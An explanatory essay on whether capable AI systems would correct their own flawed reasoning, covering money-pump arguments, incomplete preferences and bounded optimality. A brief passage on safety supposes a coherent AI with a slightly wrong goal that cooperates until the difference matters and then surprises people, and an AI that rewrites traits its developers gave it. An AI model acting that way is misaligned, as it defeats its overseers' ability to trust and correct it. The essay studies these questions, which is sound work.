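# Would a sufficiently capable AI correct its own messy or opaque reasoning?

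## What is the claim that a capable AI would correct its own flawed reasoning?

Some of an AI system's mistakes come from how it reasons rather than from facts it lacks. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether such flaws would persist as systems grow more capable. Some argue that messy or opaque reasoning puts a system at a disadvantage, so a system with enough processing power would correct its own reasoning. Others reply that shortcuts stay useful at every scale, that a system cannot detect some of its flaws by examining itself, and that some flaws would take too many resources to replace.

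The computer scientist Steve Omohundro states the claim plainly in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013): "Any irrationalities in a system are opportunities for self-improvement." His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would replace a wasteful search method because it has to make the change only once but benefits in every later game.

A more careful version appears on Arbital, a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* predicts that people will be unable to name in advance any large lapse in an advanced AI's reasoning, not that the reasoning will be perfect. Its argument is that a lapse simple enough for a human to foresee is also easy enough for the AI to find and remove. The AI's programmers or the training process may also remove the lapse.

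### Messy, opaque and suboptimal reasoning

People discussing the claim often treat three properties of reasoning as one. Reasoning is messy when it works by many overlapping, context-dependent rules of thumb rather than a single explicit procedure. An estate agent reasons this way when she prices a house by the street, the light, the roof and last month's sales, and weighs these differently each time. If the categories also lack sharp borders ("a good street"), the reasoning is fuzzy too. Reasoning is opaque when nobody can read or explain its steps. It is suboptimal when it does worse, by the system's own goals, than another method the system has the resources to run.

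Reasoning can be messy, opaque or suboptimal without being the other two. A strong chess player often sees the right move at a glance but cannot explain it, so the reasoning is good but opaque. A mathematical proof can be legible in every line and start from a false premise. A customs handbook with hundreds of exceptions is messy, but any clerk can read it. An estate agent's guess at a house's value may well be more accurate than any formula the agent has time to apply. Only suboptimal reasoning gives a system a reason to change, so anyone who expects messy or opaque reasoning to disappear has to show that it is also suboptimal.

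Reasoning can be opaque only to outsiders, like notes in a private shorthand, or also to the reasoner, like the process by which people recognise a face. Present AI systems are opaque both to people and to themselves, and understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons, according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

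Weights are the numbers that make up a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI. A network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and puts out another list. In a language model, the output gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training typically starts from random weights. In a procedure called gradient descent, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would shrink the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process over a vast number of examples. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Developers choose the examples and the score, but nobody writes the rules by which the network turns input into output, so nobody has a list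 of them to inspect.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which people can read, before they answer. But the network computes each word of that text using internal numbers, and researchers call reasoning at this level latent reasoning. A tidy chain of thought can therefore come from a process that is messy and unreadable.

### What "better" reasoning means

Judging whether one method beats another by a system's own goals requires a measure, usually expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by those goals. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

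A delivery robot whose only goal is to arrive early can take the back road or the motorway. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when blocked, and the robot thinks it is blocked one day in five. By that estimate, the motorway averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, so the robot takes it. A system has coherent preferences, whatever it values, if some assignment of utilities to outcomes makes each of its choices the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

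The "one day in five" is a prior, the probability a reasoner assigns before seeing evidence. Suppose the radio gives a traffic warning on 90 per cent of blocked days and 10 per cent of clear ones. After a warning, the robot should put the chance of a blocked motorway at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. The expected motorway journey is now about 48 minutes, so the robot switches to the back road. A second robot, identical except for a prior of 1 per cent, hears the same warning, calculates a chance of about 8 per cent and stays on the motorway. If the road is blocked one day in five, the second robot's prior is wrong, but its arithmetic is correct, so rechecking its calculations won't reveal the error. A few months of driving might.

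Errors also differ in whether they repeat. Systematic error, or bias, goes in the same direction on every attempt, while random error, or variance, changes from one attempt to the next. For example, two models might each answer a multiple-choice question thirty times, where the right answer is A. One model answers C every time. The other answers A twelve times and B, C and D six times each. Taking a vote among each model's thirty attempts would produce the right answer for the second model but not for the first.

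Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They ran a fixed model on the same question many times, usually at least thirty, with a different random seed for each run, and split its total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper defines "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error. At 0 the model errs in the same way every time, and at 1 its errors have no consistent direction. The term is easily confused with incoherent preferences, but a system that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has incoherent preferences and perfectly repeatable behaviour. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the error is. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition, and that a model with a variance of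 one thousandth and a bias of one millionth counts as highly incoherent although it hardly errs.

### Four conditions

For a system to correct a given flaw in its reasoning, four things have to be true:

1. Cost: the flaw makes the system do worse by its own goals.
2. Detection: the system can notice the flaw, or at least the losses that come from it.
3. Affordability: a better method exists, and the system has the time and computing power to run it.
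4. Installation: the system can put the better method in place, and will do so, without losing more than it gains.

The condition that a correction be worth the computing it takes excludes more flaws than it seems to. Arbital allows that some lapses might never damage the system, in which case correcting them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computing. Whether a correction is worthwhile also depends on the system's own goals, so something its makers regard as a fault may not be one relative to those goals.

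Detecting a flaw, on the other hand, doesn't require a theory of rationality, since a system can simply notice that it keeps losing money. Flaws are harder to detect when their losses are rare, delayed or easy to blame on bad luck, like the second robot's prior in its first week. Arbital also acknowledges a gap in its own argument, which is that a training process might be strong enough to produce a very capable system and still miss one particular form of incoherence. That flaw would last only if the system's own efforts to improve itself also failed to remove it.

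No machine with limited computing power can be perfectly consistent. Suppose that a lemma B makes a theorem A much easier to prove. A reasoner short of time might judge A 40 per cent likely, then consider A and B together, see how the proof would go, and judge it 70 per cent likely that both are true. A and B cannot both be true with a higher probability than A alone, so the two judgements are inconsistent, even though the reasoner received no new evidence from outside. To rule out every inconsistency of this kind, it would have to work out the consequences of everything it believes. Omohundro allows for this limit by predicting that a system will approach the best behaviour available at its level of resources. Computer scientists have a related standard called bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run in the time it has, though that program may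 still give wrong answers.

People often fail the installation condition. Someone can know that a fear of flying is baseless and still have it. Omohundro (2008) observed that humans do not understand their own mental "machine code" and can do little to change their hardware, so they work around it with therapy, hypnosis, drugs and exercise. An AI could be designed with the same limitation. Arbital describes a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms with a huge amount of computation, while its makers prevent it from altering itself or building other agents. Such a system could be powerful and still be visibly incoherent.

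More processing power helps with some of the four conditions more than others. It makes flaws easier to detect and more methods feasible, but it helps with installation only if the system has access to its own workings, and it does not make a harmless quirk harmful. A flaw remains if any one of the conditions fails. The prediction that a capable AI would have no messy reasoning therefore requires every condition to hold for every messy part, which is a much stronger claim than that the AI would stop making its most damaging errors.

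### Three routes of correction

The oldest route to correction is training by developers, who find a failure, change the data or the score, and train again. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, expects designers to have their own motives for building systems that act approximately rationally, whatever the systems themselves do. But on this route the developers' goals, rather than the system's, decide what counts as a flaw. Gradient descent removes what lowers the training score, so a habit that never lowers the score can remain, whether or not it serves the system.

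A model that thinks for longer can correct some mistakes within a single task by noticing that a step has gone wrong, going back and trying another. Hägele and colleagues think this backtracking probably explains why larger thinking budgets can make a model's errors somewhat less random, though they point out that the companies have not published how the budgets work. Averaging several independent attempts also reduces random errors, but not errors that the attempts share. It is often impractical outside a test, because an agent cannot average thirty attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the model starts the next task with the same flaws.

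In self-modification, the route Omohundro has in mind, a system would change its own code, weights or procedures, or build a successor to replace itself. It is the one route that nobody has yet observed in full. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* describes two ways it could happen. An AI might become able to understand and edit its own weights, or an AI produced by gradient descent might design a different, more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. The second would get around the original AI's opacity without resolving it.

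### Why the forecasts differ

The argument is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and about systems beyond it. Such systems might meet the detection and installation conditions in ways no existing system does. Forecasters have no direct evidence about this, so they reason from other grounds.

Omohundro's and Arbital's arguments start from an ideal reasoner and what would count as a loss for it, and conclude that capable systems will move towards the ideal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) starts instead from existing people, animals, organisations and AI models. He proposes that the more intelligent an agent is, the less it seems to pursue one consistent goal. He objects to imagining that one part of a complex system, such as its intelligence, becomes infinite while everything else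 stays the same, and then reasoning in words about what would follow.

That objection is fair, and it applies to any argument that takes the four conditions for granted. Sohl-Dickstein's own method has the opposite weakness, because it extrapolates from systems that cannot rewrite themselves to systems that perhaps can, and that ability might break the trend. He concedes that sufficiently intelligent entities may examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to become more coherent. He proposes to watch for this, and would treat intelligence and coherence rising together as a warning sign. Arbital also concedes a limit to its argument, which it expects at least some possible designs for a mind to escape.

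### What turns on the answer

If capable systems remove their own flaws, safety researchers can model a future AI as an ideal agent before anyone has built it. Otherwise, much of the research that relies on this model may not apply to the systems that get built. The essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* predicts that most safety research on strongly coherent agents, including decision theory, will be useless for aligning powerful systems. Arbital is confident in the general trend toward coherence, but advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if the AI turned out not to be coherent.

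Whether a system is coherent also affects the kind of accident it is likely to cause. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the difference mattered, then surprise people. Sohl-Dickstein compares the harm from an incoherent system to industrial accidents, and argues that such a system would show its faults at every stage of development. Engineers would therefore have more chance to foresee the harm.

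The other consequence is that an AI might remove particular traits as it corrects itself. Developers may give an AI something like curiosity or kindness that rests on a tangle of habits rather than a principle. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* describes an AI that reflects on its humanlike drive of curiosity and replaces it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. An AI could also remove bad traits if they put the system at a disadvantage. Someone might want to keep an AI incoherent as a safety measure. According to Arbital, this is possible but difficult, because the design would have to withstand both the training that produces the system and any changes the system then makes to itself.

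## Would a system have reason to want its flaws removed?

The argument that it would starts from resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that systems able to improve themselves would come to approximate rational economic behaviour, whatever goals they started with. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that operates unless something explicitly counteracts it. Together with his 2013 version, the argument has five steps:

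1. Most goals take physical and computing resources, and more resources usually make a better outcome possible.
2. An irrational system sometimes spends resources and gets nothing for them, judged by its own values.
3. It could have used those resources for its goals, so it has a reason to remove whatever caused the waste.
4. If it can change itself, it can act on that reason.
5. As it gains resources, it can afford to remove more causes of waste.

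Omohundro describes rational systems as an "attracting surface" for systems that redesign themselves, because different starting designs would all drift towards it.

Besides having bad preferences, a system can waste resources by dividing them badly among its parts. Omohundro proposes a "resource balance principle", by which a system should divide its resources so that a little more would do equal good in every part. Suppose a chess program splits its computing time between openings and endgames. If one more hour on endgames would win three extra games and one more hour on openings would win one, the program should move hours from openings to endgames until the two gains are equal.

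### The money pump

The standard illustration of step 2 is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap an item for one it prefers. The agent starts with A and ten dollars. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one cent, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, and the agent accepts both offers. It now has A again, but only $9.97. After 333 such rounds, it has A and one cent.

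Decision theorists call this a money pump. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

The agent can also lose without a trader. Omohundro's 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, using up time and energy, and never ends up better off by their own values.

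These examples show that one kind of incoherence can make an agent waste resources. Omohundro made the much broader claim in the talk that any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to losing resources for nothing. He attributed this to the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and his successors.

### What the theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

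- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference survives mixing. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent would give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is low enough, and would keep B when the risk is high enough.

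An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximising expected utility.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains no claim about losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, built a critique on this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that AI safety writers have long cited a family of theorems for the claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley goes through the usual citations and finds that none of them establishes the claim. Several resemble the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and contain nothing about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss, but only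 if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he says overlooked completeness and continuity.

Some commenters objected to the title because theorems about coherent agents do exist. One commenter tried to supply the missing theorem by combining the complete class theorem with money pumps for transitivity and completeness. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a money pump can work against an agent whose only fault is incomplete preferences.

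### Agents that cannot compare everything

An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. EJT calls this a preferential gap. If the agent were indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg, just as it would prefer a pot of eleven dollars to a pot of ten. An agent with even one preferential gap has incomplete preferences.

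A trader could try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent holds the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album for both, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two options. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again, leaving it a dollar poorer. This money pump, which EJT credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, differs from the cyclic one because the agent's preferences never required it to accept either trade.

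EJT's solution is for the agent never to choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg with the dollar when it took the album. It ranks the egg alone below the egg with the dollar, so it keeps the album and, by its own ranking, is no worse off than when it started.

He also proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has passed up A and must now choose between B and C. A conflict could arise if the policy rules out B because it is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. C would then be worse than A too. An agent that foresaw this would have kept A, so it would never have reached the choice. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

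One commenter found a case where following the policy would be a mistake. An agent reasonably chooses a lottery ticket over $50, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers $49 for the worthless ticket. The policy would make the agent refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. EJT accepted the point and limited the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

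The assumption that the agent knows its future trades was harder to defend. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference either way between A and C, and isn't indifferent between them. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a cent to get B and another cent to get A. It would then be two cents poorer than if it had taken A at once. EJT replied that an agent able to foresee the later trades would take A at once. But he also conceded that he was now less convinced that it is reasonable to assume such foresight when predicting what advanced AI will do, and that there may be reason to expect such systems to have transitive preferences after all. The concession makes sense because real systems get offers they did not foresee. But it doesn't restore the argument for complete preferences, since an agent that has them can also turn down A hoping for something better and then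 find that only worse options remain.

Another objection is that an agent following the policy, remembering its choices and sticking to them, will eventually look to an observer as if it has complete preferences. EJT agreed that this happens after a wide enough variety of decisions, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. For example, an agent that has chosen the egg over the album must then treat the egg as better than a damaged album, but it can still have no preference between the egg and an album with a dollar tucked inside. The policy also takes memory, and one commenter asked whether the agent could put that memory to better use.

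The most thorough defence of money pumps is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once the egg with the dollar is gone, it cannot count against taking the egg alone. But the two trades together leave the agent worse off than it had to be, so they form an irrational sequence, and he also holds that every irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice. Since the second choice was not irrational, the first must have been. From this he derives a rule against entering such situations, and he uses the rule to build a pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to lose.

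EJT answers that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while a forecast about AI needs a premise about what machines will do. A machine can keep a record of the options it has turned down, and if it acts on that record, Gustafsson's starting assumption is false of it. That reply is convincing for prediction. One commenter also thought the rule itself implausible. Under the rule, an agent with no preference between apples and bananas would take a banana now rather than go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even though it could then take the apple. According to EJT, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so if completeness fails, those arguments weaken too.

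Continuity is another gap, besides completeness. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) argues that an agent can avoid every guaranteed loss and still fail to maximise expected utility, because it can violate continuity. For example, an agent might refuse to accept any risk, however small, of losing its only copy of some data in exchange for an extra dollar. It would pay a cent to remove a 10 per cent risk, and the same cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be a poor bargain, but the agent gets a little safety each time, so nobody has led it into a sure loss. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable. In a summary of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Riley Harris notes that this behaviour might even be appropriate when the stakes are very high.

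### Who would run the pump?

Exploiting an agent's incoherent preferences requires knowing what they are and having the goods to trade. The essay *Agency and Coherence* argues that an agent in lifeless surroundings meets situations that exploit its preferences only occasionally, by chance, while a population of coherent agents will look for incoherent ones to exploit. Most machine-learning models are trained alone, so they face less pressure to become coherent than they would among rivals.

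A system far more capable than everyone around it would face few competent exploiters, unless other AI systems were among them. One commenter on EJT's essay suggested that a superintelligence good at forecasting could usually avoid money pumps, and that any losses to them would be small compared with its gains. The flaw would then remain but do almost no harm.

Bales adds that immunity to money pumps protects an agent less than it seems to. People lose money to traders who know the stock market better, and coherent preferences don't prevent that. A system might therefore gain more by studying the market than by searching its own preferences for cycles. The search would also take computing power, and Bales cites work suggesting that ruling out exploitation in general is computationally intractable.

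His evidence from existing institutions is that company boards face fierce competition and still often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Alice and Carol vote for X over Y, Alice and Bob for Y over Z, and Bob and Carol for Z over X, so the board as a whole has the same cyclic preferences as the agent in the money pump. The comparison is useful because a board can often change how it votes, so it isn't stuck with the flaw. Either the cycles rarely do much damage, or the alternatives, such as letting one director decide everything, are worse.

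Omohundro had an answer to the objection that there may be no one to exploit an AI's flaws. He said in the talk that markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, whereas a self-improving AI would look at every weakness it could have. But he added that the system would remove all its irrationalities if doing so didn't take too many resources.

Waste can therefore give a system reason to remove a flaw that no one exploits, if the waste is large enough. Suppose a flaw costs a system three cents each time it matters, and it matters once in a million decisions. Over a billion decisions, the system loses $30, so it should remove the flaw if finding it, fixing it and checking the repair cost less than that. Over a trillion decisions, the loss is $30,000, which can justify a much more expensive repair. This supports Omohundro's expectation that systems will remove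 more flaws as they grow, but a system gets no reason from this argument to remove flaws that never affect its decisions.

### Is it a loss by the agent's own values?

Omohundro counts resources as wasted only if the system gets nothing for them by its own values, and it is unclear what those values imply when an agent's preferences are cyclic. After one round of the pump, the agent has A and $9.97 where it used to have A and $10, which is worse in a direct comparison. But the agent also prefers A with $9.97 to B with $9.98, B with $9.98 to C with $9.99, and C with $9.99 to A with $10. Those three preferences led it to accept the trades, and taken in sequence they rank its final holdings above its original ones. Judging the agent worse off for losing three cents therefore means relying on the direct comparison and ignoring the other three preferences.

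An inconsistency in one of an agent's preferences can spread to others. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly one dollar in some trades and exactly two in others. It will buy an apple for two dollars and then sell it for one, without counting either trade as a loss, so it is in effect indifferent between having one dollar and having two. Repeating the trades makes it indifferent to larger and larger differences in money, and its valuations of anything else it values in dollars become inconsistent too. Similarly, in ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets a reasoner prove anything. Such an agent could apparently justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more so.

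Bales finds a related problem in self-improvement. Suppose an agent with the preferences in the money pump designs a successor without the cycle. The agent has to drop one of its preferences, so it might build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as spending money to make things worse. One of EJT's commenters raised the possibility that an agent could instead keep the cycle and stop caring about the money it loses.

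Katja Grace (2021) shares some of this doubt. In a footnote to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, she writes that it is unclear whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can pay for three swaps and end up with the item they started with and less money. They can notice the loss by comparing what they have now with what they had before the swaps, and it matters to them because money is useful for many purposes unrelated to A, B or C. The contradiction would spread to all their other preferences only if they followed every chain of trades to its end, which an agent with limited time won't do. A system that compares the start of a sequence of trades with the end will register a loss and have something to correct, but one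 that judges each trade separately will see every trade as an improvement. Greater intelligence would probably make the longer comparison more likely, but the preferences themselves do not require it.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace was answering an argument from AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. If so, we could not predict anything an AI will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Bales makes the same objection and concludes that forecasters would need separate evidence about what the system values.

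Grace replies that a creature isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. It may have actual preferences of its own, and those may conflict. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, more than the original price, for a membership that covers only evenings and so excludes the morning classes. The program may have valued that exact sequence of purchases, but if it wanted the user to have a good membership and keep their money, it has wasted money and has a reason to change.

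She names three ways the pressure could act: the system may reform itself, its makers or the selection process may make it more coherent, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the resulting system to be more consistent and more effective at pursuing goals. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, for example, spends much of its effort undoing its recent work and would get further under any one of them.

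This conclusion is more modest than Omohundro's and withstands the objections better. It requires only agents that have preferences, lose something by their inconsistency, and can notice and change it, not a theorem covering every possible agent. Grace says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. She also warns against reading too much into this, since reform depends on how hard it is, and computers have quickly done things that took humans far longer. Bales mentions evidence that other animals often choose more consistently than people do, perhaps because a mind that takes in more complex information has more preferences to keep consistent. If so, gains in intelligence could create new inconsistencies while removing old ones.

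A system could also relieve the pressure Grace describes by cutting waste without making its reasoning any less messy. The gym program could stop losing money by working out a single consistent value for every feature of a membership, or by adding a rule to compare the final deal with the first offer before paying. The second repair would leave it with one more rule of thumb than before.

### Is expected utility the only place to stop?

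Maximising expected utility would be the only stable end point of self-redesign if every other system kept finding waste to remove. An agent with preferential gaps, which are pairs of options it neither ranks nor treats as equally good, may be an exception. If it never ends up with something it ranks below an option it could have had, it has no waste to remove. It could fill each gap by adopting a preference, but it would gain nothing it values by doing so.

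Such an agent resembles a committee whose members have different utility functions, and which prefers one outcome to another only if all of them agree. One reader conjectured in the comments that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as though it draws one utility function at random before a game and follows it to the end. EJT thought this roughly matched an existing theorem. On that view, expected utility still describes much of what the agent does, but the agent is not converging on any single utility function.

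Not every version of the committee does well. EJT discusses a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth that the agent trade only for something it strictly prefers. This policy protects the agent with the egg and the dollar from the trader. But suppose the agent has only the egg, and could trade it for the album and then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. It refuses the first trade because it does not prefer the album to the egg, so it never gets the dollar. A system that noticed this would have a reason to change its policy, though not necessarily to complete its preferences.

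One commenter listed three practical reasons a capable system might have gaps in its preferences: ranking every possible trade could take too much computing, the system might copy human values that are themselves incomplete, or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Others replied that an agent maximising expected utility is a simple and natural design, so developers who tried to build the most powerful agent they could, without understanding in detail how it worked, would probably end up with something close to it. Money-pump arguments can't settle whether that is true, because it depends on which designs training is likely to find.

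*Contra "Strong Coherence"* rejects the idea that humans, animals or powerful AI converge on a fixed final goal. It describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions, and presents this as a more plausible account of how intelligent systems come to value things. It also calls for evidence on which training environments select for coherence and how strongly, and on whether any actual system becomes more coherent as it is trained.

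## Are mental shortcuts mistakes, or the best use of limited computing power?

A system that tries not to waste resources has to count the computing power it uses to think as one of them. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and usually gives a good enough answer, but sometimes gives a wrong one. If the extra computation needed to avoid an error is worth more than what the error loses, the system would do worse by switching to the more accurate method.

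The usual definition of rationality ignores the computation needed to choose an action. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computation takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on the clock.

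### The best program instead of the best action

Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs. To see the difference, let f be a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. Let V(f, E) be the average utility of following f across a class of environments E, weighted by how likely each environment is. The perfectly rational rule is

f* = argmax V(f, E), over all possible rules f

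where "argmax" means the choice that makes the value largest. Nothing in this definition limits f, so f* may be a rule that no computer could follow in time. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on machine M

V(l, M, E) is the average utility when machine M runs program l in environment E. V automatically accounts for thinking time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

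Some program always meets this standard. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. But the definition doesn't explain how to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

They work out simpler cases, using a machine that reads addresses and sends letters to bins. If each second of computing carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its time penalty. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and sorts 80 per cent of letters correctly, while a careful one takes 3 seconds and sorts 95 per cent correctly. If a correctly sorted letter earns 1 point and each second subtracts 0.10, the quick procedure scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 on average and the careful one 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The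 machine should use the quick procedure, although it misdirects four times as many letters. If the machine becomes twice as fast, the scores become 0.75 and 0.80, and it should switch to the careful one. People who expect a more powerful system to abandon its shortcuts have this pattern in mind.

The best program can also be a mixture. Suppose that thinking time carries no penalty, but the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. The quick procedure alone finishes in time for 90 per cent of letters and sorts 72 per cent of all letters correctly. The careful one alone finishes for 70 per cent and sorts about 67 per cent correctly. Running the quick procedure first and then the careful one sorts 81 per cent correctly (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.95). Two overlapping rules do better here than either alone, so messy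 reasoning can be the best available. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". Dennett's example was a philosophy department's PhD admissions.

### When a biased estimate is the right one

The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same standard to people. On their account, the best heuristic for a decision is the one with the highest value of

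expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

In this formula, the loss is what the person could have done with that time and attention instead. Researchers use the formula to ask whether a known bias is a mistake or a sensible way to save time and attention.

One such bias is anchoring, in which people's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to the number they started from. It can occur even when people think for as long as is worthwhile, although psychologists long took it as evidence that people think too little. Suppose someone's first guess is that there are 20 people in a hall, when there are 100. Each round of thought halves the remaining error and costs 8 pence, and the person pays a penny for every unit by which the final guess is wrong. The first round moves the guess to 60 and saves 40 pence, the second moves it to 80 and saves 20, and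 the third moves it to 90 and saves 10. A fourth round would save only 5 pence, so the person should stop at 90. Someone who started from 180 should stop at 110 for the same reason, so both final guesses are biased towards their starting points.

If thinking took one-eighth as much effort, the first person would continue for three more rounds and stop just short of 99. The bias shrinks as thinking takes less effort, but some remains as long as thinking takes any effort at all.

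An obvious objection to this example is that the person could notice that the last adjustment was 10, infer that the remaining error is also 10, and add it with almost no extra effort. Real estimates are less regular. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, the mind proposes random adjustments and accepts only some, approaching the ideal answer over many steps. But the objection does reveal a limit on applying these results to AI, because a heuristic is the best one only relative to the mental operations available. Lieder and Griffiths assume, for example, that people can count and recall things but cannot apply Bayes' theorem as a single mental operation. A system able to modify itself could add new operations, and an old shortcut might then stop being worthwhile.

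Faster thinking can also make it worthwhile to think more before acting. Suppose one mental simulation picks the better option 70 per cent of the time, and a vote among three picks it 78 per cent of the time. If acting takes 3 seconds and each simulation takes 1, a person makes 0.175 good choices per second with one simulation and 0.131 with three. If each simulation takes only a tenth of a second, the figures are 0.226 and 0.238, so the extra simulations become worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths report a similar calculation by other researchers, in which a single simulation is best whenever acting takes no more than three times as long as simulating.

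How closely people follow the best strategy is still uncertain. In studies of planning that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, but their choices matched the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. When a model's predictions fail, researchers also revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, and with enough freedom to do that they could make almost any bias look optimal. The claim that a bias is optimal is more convincing when they measure that time and effort separately.

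Optimisation can also produce new shortcuts. Lieder and other colleagues built a program that searched for good ways to choose among bets when people had to uncover the possible payoffs one at a time. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much likelier than the others, the program's rule was to check only the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that was good enough. Researchers had not described this rule before, and in a follow-up experiment people used it in the situations where it works best. A system that considered how much computation thinking takes when redesigning itself might therefore add some heuristics and remove others.

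### Is processing power ever sufficient?

Enough computing power can make shortcuts unnecessary for a small, fixed problem. Players can fill a noughts-and-crosses board in at most 362,880 different orders, so a computer can check every game and doesn't need a rule about taking the centre square. The computation required for many other problems grows much faster than any plausible increase in hardware.

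Suppose a doctor wants to reason exactly about n yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether the patient smokes or has a particular infection. The most direct method assigns a probability to each of the 2^n combinations of answers and adds up the probabilities of those that match the evidence. At 10^18 steps a second, a computer would need about a millisecond for 50 facts and about 40,000 years for 100. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more fact in the same time, and one a million times faster could handle about 20 more.

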